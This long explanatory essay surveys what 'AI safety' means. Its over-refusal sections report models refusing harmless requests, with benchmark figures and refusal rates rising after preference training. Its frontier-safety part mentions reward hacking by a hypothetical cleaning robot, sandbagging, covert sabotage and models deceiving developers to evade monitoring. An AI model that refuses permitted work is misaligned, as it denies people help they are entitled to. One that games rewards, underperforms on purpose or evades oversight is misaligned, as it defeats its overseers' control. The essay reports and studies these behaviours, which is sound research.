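Over-refusal is a model's refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". The best-known early test for over-refusal is XSTest, from 2023. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes it as having 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. The unsafe prompts are included because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

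Researchers still use XSTest, which is part of a group of tests called HELM Safety. Most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) suggests that these tests may no longer be fine-grained enough to distinguish the leading models.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. A chatbot may decline the exact request but offer something useful instead, or it may lecture the user and end the conversation. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a scale from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a shutdown that blocks even safe requests on related subjects. A simple count of refusals would group all scores from 3 to 5 together.

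Newer tests still find plenty of over-refusal in strong models. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused the benign ones 91.7% of the time, although there were only 12 of these, each tried five times. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the time across the whole set, which is not clearly better because the set also includes borderline prompts. Anthropic may prefer to turn away many biologists rather than help one poisoner. The framing of the prompts also affected the results. One change in framing raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro from 0.6% to 86.7%.

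*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave models a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, but had to exclude a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, from the analysis because it refused so often. In one task it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure outcome came first. Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused nothing. Caution about weapons cannot explain Opus 5.5's refusals, which seem to have been reactions to wording. The safety filter gives no reason for a refusal, so the experimenters couldn't find out more.

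Training can produce over-refusal too. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports refusal rates for the Apertus family of open models before and after the training stage that teaches a model which answers people prefer. On the hard prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of mostly harmless requests that look dangerous, refusals rose from 3.6% to 81.5% for the smaller model and from 2.9% to 67.6% for the larger one. Some of these prompts deserve a refusal, so not all of the increase is over-refusal.

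Is over-refusal the price of safety? The evidence conflicts. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models which refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% for safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no relationship across 21 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. Their results on OR-Bench include these:

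| Model | Harmful prompts with an unsafe answer | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Most of the 21 models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Some, like Airavata, did badly on both unsafe answers and mistaken refusals, and including such models could hide a trade-off that exists among better ones. Still, Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, so at least on this test, a model can have a low rate of unsafe answers without a very high rate of mistaken refusals.

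Models wrongly refuse harmless prompts more often on some subjects than on others. In *SSP-Bench*, they refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history or politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. In an example from Al Hasan and Biswas, a user wrote of being proud to be Jewish, and Llama-3-8B declined to respond on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. A rule against insulting a group can thus lead a model to refuse members of that group when they write about themselves.

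### Twelve hazards in one list

The AILuminate benchmark shows how broad the trust-and-safety idea of safety can be. MLCommons, a non-profit association with members from industry and universities, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation. The benchmark covers twelve hazards in three groups.

| Group | Hazards | Example of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons | An answer may describe nerve gas but may not help anyone make it |
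| Non-physical | Intellectual property; defamation; non-violent crimes; hate; privacy | An answer may demean people for their politics or profession but not for sensitive personal characteristics |
| Contextual | Specialised advice (election, financial, health, legal); sexual content | An answer may give medical advice if it includes a disclaimer |

A product engineer would recognise the first group, and a libel lawyer would recognise defamation, defined here as a verifiably false statement likely to injure a living person's reputation. The weapons category overlaps with frontier safety. Few people outside AI would think of copyright infringement as a safety problem.

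The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard, and the overall score is the percentage of answers that violate the policy. A system gets the top grade, "Excellent", if no more than 0.1% of its answers do. Ghosh and colleagues base the lower grades on a comparison with a reference system derived from the two best-scoring small open models. "Very Good", for example, means at most half as many violations as the reference. The standard will therefore rise as the small models improve, much as ISO and IEC want the acceptable level of risk to change with technology.

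Every violation counts equally in the overall grade. If one system libels eleven people and another gives eleven sets of instructions for nerve gas, and neither does anything else wrong, both have a violation rate of 0.09% and earn an "Excellent". The separate grades for each hazard would show the difference, since eleven failures in 1,000 weapons prompts is 1.1%, but a buyer who looks only at the overall grade would not see it.

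The score does not penalise over-refusal, so a system that declined all 12,000 prompts would also be rated "Excellent". The raters check whether specialised advice includes a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is true. One of the lawsuits against OpenAI concerns a schedule for reducing epilepsy medication, which would apparently pass if it came with a line about consulting a doctor. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they made their list to classify hazardous content, not to assess "the risk of actual harm".

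The published grades are mostly good. Stanford HAI reports a grade of "Very Good" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large with external filters in place, though both models are now old. Nearly every system did worse when testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its rules. In an early study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement.

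The safety test also consists of single questions and answers. MLCommons excludes hazards that emerge over repeated interactions, and it counts bias as one of them. The test therefore does not cover anything like the months of conversation described in the lawsuits against chatbot companies.

### Who writes the rules

Much of what these policies forbid is legal. An American may legally publish most hateful opinions and a great deal of pornography. A company can block a chatbot's answer without a court finding that it would cause harm. Hao and colleagues fairly describe the choice of what to filter as "a normative governance decision", and a private company usually makes it.

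The right rules also vary by country. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but generally legal in the United States. Defamation law favours the speaker much more in the United States than in England. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote AILuminate's guidelines to fit American cultural norms and without a public comment period, although they intend the benchmark for general use worldwide. Its rule on hate allows a chatbot to demean people for their political affiliation. A country with a history of political violence might well choose a different rule.

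What a model may say also depends on the product. Erotic fiction may be the main purpose of one service but unacceptable in a children's tutor, so AILuminate lets companies leave out the contextual hazards. Setting rules for a general-purpose chatbot is harder, because it serves both a nurse asking about overdoses and a teenager who may be planning one.

Companies control the rules, so outsiders have little say in them. Social media companies have at least created some ways to complain, including the Oversight Board that Facebook set up in 2020. A chatbot user who gets an unexplained refusal can usually do little except rephrase the question or try a competitor. Companies also make misjudgements that no classifier would catch, as Google did in 2024 when its Gemini image generator produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Critics increasingly describe trust and safety work as a whole as censorship.

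Moderators reply that a service without rules also drives people out. Women who receive threats stop posting, and buyers who lose money to fraud stop buying. TSPA makes a commercial version of this argument, saying that a company that doesn't limit abuse is likely to harm its users' experience, its reputation and its profits. This is the industry's account of its own motives, and Guarna's history of eBay gives some reason to read it sceptically. But the basic point is hard to deny, because a forum full of spam is of little use to people.

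The argument is weaker for private conversations with a chatbot. If somebody asks for a cruel joke, nobody else has to read it or leaves the service over it. The argument is stronger when the output reaches other people, for example when a pupil uses a chatbot to write fifty abusive messages to a classmate, or when a chatbot posts its replies in a public thread. A company could reasonably have stricter rules on insults for a chatbot that posts in public than for the same model in a private conversation.

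## Responsible AI: treating unfairness as a harm

A trust-and-safety filter checks one answer at a time, but unfair treatment usually shows up only in comparisons between people. Researchers in responsible AI, or AI ethics, make those comparisons for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care, whom the police stop, and whom a judge sends to jail.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 42% dealt mainly with fairness and discrimination and 23% with privacy and surveillance. The rest covered subjects such as copyright, misinformation and the working conditions of people who label data.

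These researchers tend to look for the cause of a failure outside the software. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers often blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame institutions whose old inequalities the system absorbs and spreads. In a well-known example, the developers of an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care used patients' past medical costs to estimate how ill they were. But less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

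### Gender Shades

An audit in this field usually gives a system comparable cases from different groups and compares the results. One of the founding audits, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies people in photographs as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one existing set of test photographs and 86% of another, so a good overall score could hide failures on darker-skinned people.

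Buolamwini and Gebru built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale. These were the error rates in 2017:

| | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
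| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the first column would not have known how badly the products did on darker-skinned women. Separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people would have helped, but they would still have understated the problem, because the products did worst on people in both groups.

The European portraits were generally better than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and the politicians varied widely in skin type. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

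The figures are for software from 2017 and can't be used to judge current products. The audit also tested how well software guesses gender, and a wrong guess rarely does much harm. Police forces, however, use face recognition to identify suspects, and a wrong match can lead to a false accusation. Buolamwini and Gebru raised that danger but did not test for it.

### Auditing language models that read job applications

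Economists have long tested employers by sending out equivalent applications under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did the same with fourteen language models. They took about 6,000 real American job postings and wrote four pairs of profiles for each, 24,024 pairs in all. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model had to say "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

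OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the rest, it accepted only the White-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named one 443 times. The gap across all pairs was 2.12 percentage points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points that economists found among large American employers.

None of the thirteen newer models clearly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by between 0.6 and 3.0 points, and the other six had smaller gaps that could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers trained the old bias out, overshot, then moved towards neutrality. The first part is plausible, although the audit included only one model from 2023. The return to neutrality is doubtful, because the newest model, GLM-5.1 from April 2026, still favoured Black names by 1.6 points. Gao and colleagues consider a preference in either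 direction unfair.

The answer also depends on what the auditor asks. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini accepted women slightly more often than men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave the same model male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked it to estimate a salary. In the role of a recruiter, it estimated $899 more for the men on average. All five models they tested estimated higher pay for men, by roughly 1% to 3%.

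Some of that gap came from wording. The male versions used descriptions such as "technical" and the female versions used "understanding" and the like, because people often write about men and women that way. When both versions had the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. GPT-4o-mini's maker could cite the first audit as evidence that the model doesn't disadvantage women, while a critic could cite the second as evidence that it does.

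A rejected applicant has a harder task than an auditor because she has to show what happened to her own application. Applicants are suing Workday, which sells recruitment software to thousands of employers, for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In June 2026 a federal judge let their claims under California law proceed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. In November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company asked the court to stop the applicants from suing as a group, arguing that each customer decides which features to switch on and that there is no evidence its AI scored them.

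### Why two kinds of fairness conflict

Almost everyone agrees that two candidates who differ only in name should get the same answer. But real people differ in many ways at once, so researchers need another standard of fairness for comparing them.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. It reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant the same for everybody, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received one went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides had their numbers right. Her argument uses four quantities, which a researcher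 can calculate for each group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool labels high risk.
- The miss rate is the share of people who reoffend but whom the tool labels low risk.
- The predictive value, *PPV*, is the share of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend.

ProPublica wanted equal error rates, meaning that both groups have the same false-positive rate and the same miss rate. Northpointe wanted equal predictive value. Chouldechova's identity ties the four quantities together:

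false-positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*) ÷ *PPV* × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have different base rates but the same predictive value and miss rate, the formula forces their false-positive rates apart. Suppose the predictive value is 0.7 and the miss rate 0.3 in both groups, and each group has 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
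| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone with a high-risk label | 500 | 300 |
| False alarms | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

The tool catches 70% of the reoffenders, which is 350 people in Group A and 210 in Group B. Since these people must make up 70% of everyone with the label, the tool labels 500 people in Group A and 300 in Group B. The other 150 and 90 are false alarms, which make up 30% of the people in Group A who do not reoffend and about 13% of those in Group B. A person who will not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to get the label in Group A as in Group B.

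An engineer could raise Group B's false-positive rate to 30% by labelling another 120 harmless people high risk, but then only half of Group B's high-risk labels would be correct, against 70% of Group A's. Or she could cut Group A's false-positive rate to 13% while keeping 70% of its high-risk labels correct, but the tool would catch only 150 of Group A's 500 reoffenders. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives.

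In the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Because these rates differed, any cut-off that gave COMPAS equal predictive value for both groups had to give it different error rates for each. The rates themselves are also open to dispute, because reoffending is recorded only when someone is caught, and police do not watch every neighbourhood equally.

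Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Which errors matter most depends on what people do with the score. A false alarm is more harmful when a high score brings a longer sentence, but a miss is more harmful when it brings extra medical care. Even equal error rates may not make a score fair. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, points out that they can hide unequal rates among people with similar criminal records.

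### Amsterdam chooses a measure

No measurement can tell a government which kind of fairness to want, so somebody has to choose. Officials in Amsterdam did so for a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* includes these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
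|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of these measures suggest bias against foreigners, but the last suggests bias against Dutch people, because the model was wrong more often when it flagged them.

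The city decided that applicants from every group should be equally likely to be investigated by mistake, since investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. Its engineers gave some past cases more weight than others in training. In tests, this removed most of the gap between nationalities but widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

The city then used the model on real applications from June to August 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations but wasn't much better than the city's staff at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city shelved it that November.

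Amsterdam was unusually open about its choice, but the choice is still debatable. A taxpayer might say that a flag should mean the same thing whoever receives it. An immigrant with a faultless application might reply that she shouldn't face more suspicion because of other people's mistakes. Both positions are reasonable, and voters and politicians can disagree about them as they do about taxes. A company that advertises an "unbiased" system without explaining what that means has taken a side in this argument, perhaps without realizing it.

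### Refused loans and pictures of surgeons

A refused loan is an allocation harm, in which somebody loses money, work, care or freedom. AI systems can also cause representational harms by depicting groups unfairly, for example by drawing every surgeon as a man. Silva counted 883 ethics papers that dealt mainly with allocation harms and 690 that dealt mainly with representational harms. Another 205 dealt with products that work worse for some groups, as the face-analysis software tested in *Gender Shades* did.

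A single system can do both kinds of harm. Keita and colleagues also asked their models to write a short rationale for each candidate. The models described the women with more words for warmth and fewer for agency, largely repeating the descriptions the researchers had put in the résumés. A manager who reads such a rationale may then decide against the woman.

Depiction is harder to judge than lending because there is often no correct answer. A bank can at least check whether its borrowers repaid. But suppose women are 10% of a country's chief executives and a user asks for a hundred pictures of chief executives. People who want the pictures to match the country's actual chief executives will prefer ten women, while people who worry that pictures shape ambitions may prefer about fifty, to match the population.

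The law seldom settles questions about how AI should depict people, because no particular person has lost a job or a loan. Companies decide instead, and are easily criticized for their choices. Google's image generator produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers because the company had tried to make it show a wider range of people.

### NIST lists "safe" and "fair" separately

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Safety and fairness are two of them, and the other five cover reliability, security, accountability, explainability and privacy.

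NIST calls a system safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment", which is close to the engineers' definition. It lists fairness separately, covering equality, equity, harmful bias and discrimination. Bias can come from institutions and society, from unrepresentative data, or from the way people interpret a system's output, even if nobody intends it. NIST adds that a system with balanced predictions may still be unfair, for instance if disabled people cannot use it.

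The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights also separated safety from discrimination. NIST expects the characteristics in its framework to conflict at times and, much like Chouldechova, leaves people to resolve those conflicts according to their values. Listing safety and fairness separately also makes it easy for a government to keep safety and drop fairness. NIST is now revising its framework.

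### Is unfair treatment a safety matter?

Some researchers think unfairness is a safety problem. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply theories that safety scientists developed from plane crashes and nuclear accidents. Those accidents showed that a system can fail even when no part is broken. Similarly, a health-care algorithm predicted costs, as its designers asked, but misjudged Black patients' needs. The designers had worried about bias but overlooked this source of it. Kroll and colleagues count that as poor perception of risk, the same kind of failure that preceded the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) also discusses the case for treating ethics and safety as one broad field.

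Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) turn the comparison into a procedure in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*. They map a process, look for steps where unfairness could arise, rate each hazard by impact and likelihood, and propose safeguards, much as IEC's engineers did with the blade. They tried it on recruitment at a machinery company and a public higher-education institution and found hazards in up to 27% of the process elements. Staff confirmed that the hazards were relevant and thought most of the safeguards were appropriate, but saw obstacles to implementing them. These results are encouraging but do not show that hiring became fairer.

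The argument for treating unfairness as a safety harm is strongest in health care, because a patient who misses treatment can suffer the kind of injury that safety engineers have always counted as harm. It is weaker for a refused loan, and weaker still for a stereotyped picture of a surgeon. The engineering practice of tolerating a small remaining risk when removing it would cost too much also fits badly with fairness. An employer who rejects a woman because of her sex cannot normally defend himself by showing that he rarely does it.

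Other researchers think "safety" is the wrong word. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic*, argues that the term directs attention to visible accidents and away from structural harm, meaning the routine disadvantage a system imposes on a group while working as intended. In his example, an AI system rejects a job applicant for reasons that correlate with her gender or race. The software has no obvious bug and nobody has hacked it. She must prove that it discriminated against her, but it gives no reasons for its decision, and the government safety initiatives of late 2023 did not require any. Deepak fears that the word could give a "veneer of safety" to racist predictive policing, discriminatory insurance prices and software that keeps gig workers' pay low.

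Parts of this argument are weak. The engineers' definition doesn't limit safety to visible harm, and engineers spend much of their time looking for hidden hazards. Deepak also suggests that enthusiasm for AI safety had pushed structural harm aside in the EU's AI Act, mainly because politicians had begun to speak of safe AI rather than people's safety. But the Act as adopted explicitly protects fundamental rights and treats many hiring systems as high-risk. His example of the rejected applicant is more convincing. In the Workday case, the two sides still dispute whether the company's AI scored the applicants.

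Silva objects mainly to the priorities of safety research. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in their abstracts and none named Black communities. These counts are low partly because Silva normally classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics rather than safety. Another finding does not depend on those categories: of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Several of the others dealt with harm caused by safety measures, such as toxicity filters that work badly for speakers of African American English.

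Safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one group. They report that ethics researchers object to speculation about extinction because it takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI already harms. Engineers on the safety side, they report, complain that a demand for "justice" is hard to turn into a change to a model.

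Silva's figures give only limited support to the complaint about lost attention. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. But ethics papers kept a share of 5% to 7%, and their yearly number rose from 318 to 1,213. At the general AI and language-processing conferences, however, their share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. Paper counts also don't show whether ethics researchers lost funding or politicians' attention.

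## Frontier safety: preventing catastrophe

Ethics researchers criticize safety researchers for speculating about human extinction, and the field did begin that way. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, published a long plan for "Friendly AI", meaning a machine far more intelligent than people that would still act in their interests. He thought a machine could endanger people without being malicious. In a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine built only to make paper clips uses up the whole planet, including people, as raw material.

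Many computer scientists thought this was science fiction, and the name "Friendly AI" reinforced that impression. Some people still prefer it to "safe AI". They argue that a human can be friendly to an ant but never safe for it, because any human is strong enough to crush it.

### From Friendly AI to cleaning robots

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for leading AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research, and by that summer it had awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. Some projects studied how to keep a superintelligent system's goals in line with human values. Others studied how software could explain its decisions or how people could keep control of autonomous weapons, so researchers could now get a grant for making AI safe without believing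 that AI might kill everyone.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, dealt with accidents, which it defined as unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its main example was an office cleaning robot. If the robot earns a reward for seeing no mess, it may cover the mess up or switch off its own camera. It may knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or push a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting. It may also fail in a factory after training in an office, and its owner may be too busy to check most of its work.

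Amodei and his colleagues argued that people could usefully discuss such accidents without invoking superintelligence, and a mechanical engineer could accept all their examples. But the same faults would do far more harm in a more powerful system. A cleaning robot that hides dirt to earn a reward is a nuisance, but an AI that falsified drug trials for the same reason could kill thousands of people.

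David Krueger, a machine-learning professor in Montreal and a founding research director of Britain's AI safety institute, thinks this broadening was partly strategic. By his account, people who feared extinction adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable, and stretched it to cover problems such as self-driving car crashes. The plan partly worked, but it also diluted the phrase. Krueger recalls that a fellow research director at the British institute called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher.

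Krueger is giving his impression of other people's motives, and there is also an innocent explanation, since a cleaning robot and a superintelligence could go wrong in similar ways. But people in the field did think tactically about vocabulary. Around 2017 some of them wanted to replace "AI risk" with "AI accidents", so that officials who might laugh at talk of extinction would see it as the extreme end of a range that began with car crashes. Opponents replied that an accident happens when a system departs from its normal behaviour, whereas they feared systems that would cause a disaster by doing exactly what their designers had specified. They also predicted that university departments would relabel ordinary robotics as safety research to get funding, as chemists had once relabelled their work as nanotechnology.

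People who wanted the narrower meaning back coined new terms, including "AI existential safety" and "AI notkilleveryoneism", a half-joking phrase from social media that clearly excluded work on self-driving cars. Many technical researchers switched to "AI alignment", the problem of making an AI system's goals match those of its designers or of humanity. Krueger finds that people now often use "AI safety" as shorthand for preventing extinction again, although they also use it for much else.

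### Working backwards from a disaster

Frontier developers cannot wait for a catastrophe before they act, so they start by naming one they want to prevent, such as terrorists killing thousands of people with a virus. They then set a capability threshold, which is what a model would have to be able to do to make that outcome much more likely. They test each new model against the threshold and decide in advance what they will do if the model crosses it, which may mean adding safeguards or stopping work.

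Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded in 2021, published an early framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the policy originally paired levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level for which the company could not provide adequate safeguards.

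The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set capability thresholds for the company's models. Anthropic could release a model with its standard safeguards if the model was far enough below the thresholds, but could release a model above a threshold only with stricter safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards, which included better protection against theft and filters for questions about weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but could not rule it out.

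A test of this kind can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If testers fail to get useful weapons advice, the model may not know enough, or the testers may not have asked in the right way. A model may also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI, therefore asks testers to be at least as skilled at drawing out a model's abilities as the relevant attackers would be. Testers should have access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

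Anthropic has also moved away from relying on threshold tests alone. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports assess whether a model might secretly undermine the work people give it. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause on its own. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, opens with recommendations for the whole industry, then sets out a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and a system of risk reports, with rules for publication and external review. The old safety levels appear only in an appendix,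 and another appendix contains commitments that relate to competitors.

Anthropic still uses capability thresholds, but a worrying result now leads mainly to a published argument about whether the risk is acceptable. Outsiders can criticise that argument, which they couldn't do with a private decision, but Anthropic has not promised to stop at any particular point regardless of what its rivals do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and said flexibility was the new policy's fundamental design principle.

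The EU's code keeps the older approach. A company that signs it must define measurable capability tiers for each main risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. It must leave a safety margin, because a model may improve after testing or somebody may get around its safeguards. The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, then add safeguards and reassess the risks. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a signatory with lenient criteria may never have to stop.

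### How the law defines a catastrophe

GovAI notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. A legislature that imposes fines has to define catastrophe more precisely than a company does. California's definition is in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's is in the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", and the code of practice specifies what the term covers.

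| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | "Catastrophic risk" | "Catastrophic risk" | "Systemic risk" |
| Which risks | "foreseeable and material" | "foreseeable and material" | "specific to high-impact capabilities" |
| How much harm | Death or serious injury to "more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in property damage | Death or serious injury to "more than fifty people", or over $1 billion in property damage | "significant impact on the Union market", which can spread "at scale" |
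| How it happens | In "a single incident" | In "a single incident" | No such limit |
| What the model does | Gives "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with "no meaningful human oversight"; or evades the control of its developer or user | The same | Companies must always consider these weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, and must look for other risks |
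| Fundamental rights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | One of five types of risk |

The two American definitions are almost identical because New York copied California's. Their threshold of 50 is a political choice, and both states had earlier used higher numbers. New York's original law used the term "critical harm" and set the line at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In an analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53, the California State Assembly described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

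Both states' definitions of catastrophe exclude many harms. If a chatbot contributed to a thousand separate suicides, they would not qualify because the deaths would not come from a single incident. A stock market crash would not qualify either, since a fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Both states also exclude the risk from information that anyone can already find in much the same form elsewhere. A company could therefore argue that its model's advice on nerve gas creates no catastrophic risk because the same chemistry is in library books. Unfair hiring or marking falls outside both definitions however many people it affects.

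Developers must report a "critical safety incident" even if it injures no one. For example, they must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. American product law similarly requires companies to report some dangerous defects before anyone gets hurt. California allows 15 days for most reports and New York 72 hours, but both require a warning within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury.

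Neither California nor New York tells a developer where to set its thresholds. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework describing how it sets them, and the state can fine it for violating that framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. A developer may revise its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. This seems to reward modest promises, since a developer cannot be fined for failing to pause if its framework never promised a pause.

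New York's original law was stricter. It banned large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it required annual independent audits. Cooley reports that the amended law has neither provision. California's SB 53 came after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. The California State Assembly describes SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach".

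The EU's definition is wider. It has no minimum number of victims, and companies looking for systemic risks must draw on examples that include discrimination, loss of privacy, and threats to democracy and to animal welfare. The code also lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk. But a risk qualifies only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A biased essay marker probably does not qualify, because a much weaker system can mark essays unfairly. Companies must always consider four risks, including harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The two states' definitions include no equivalent of harmful manipulation.

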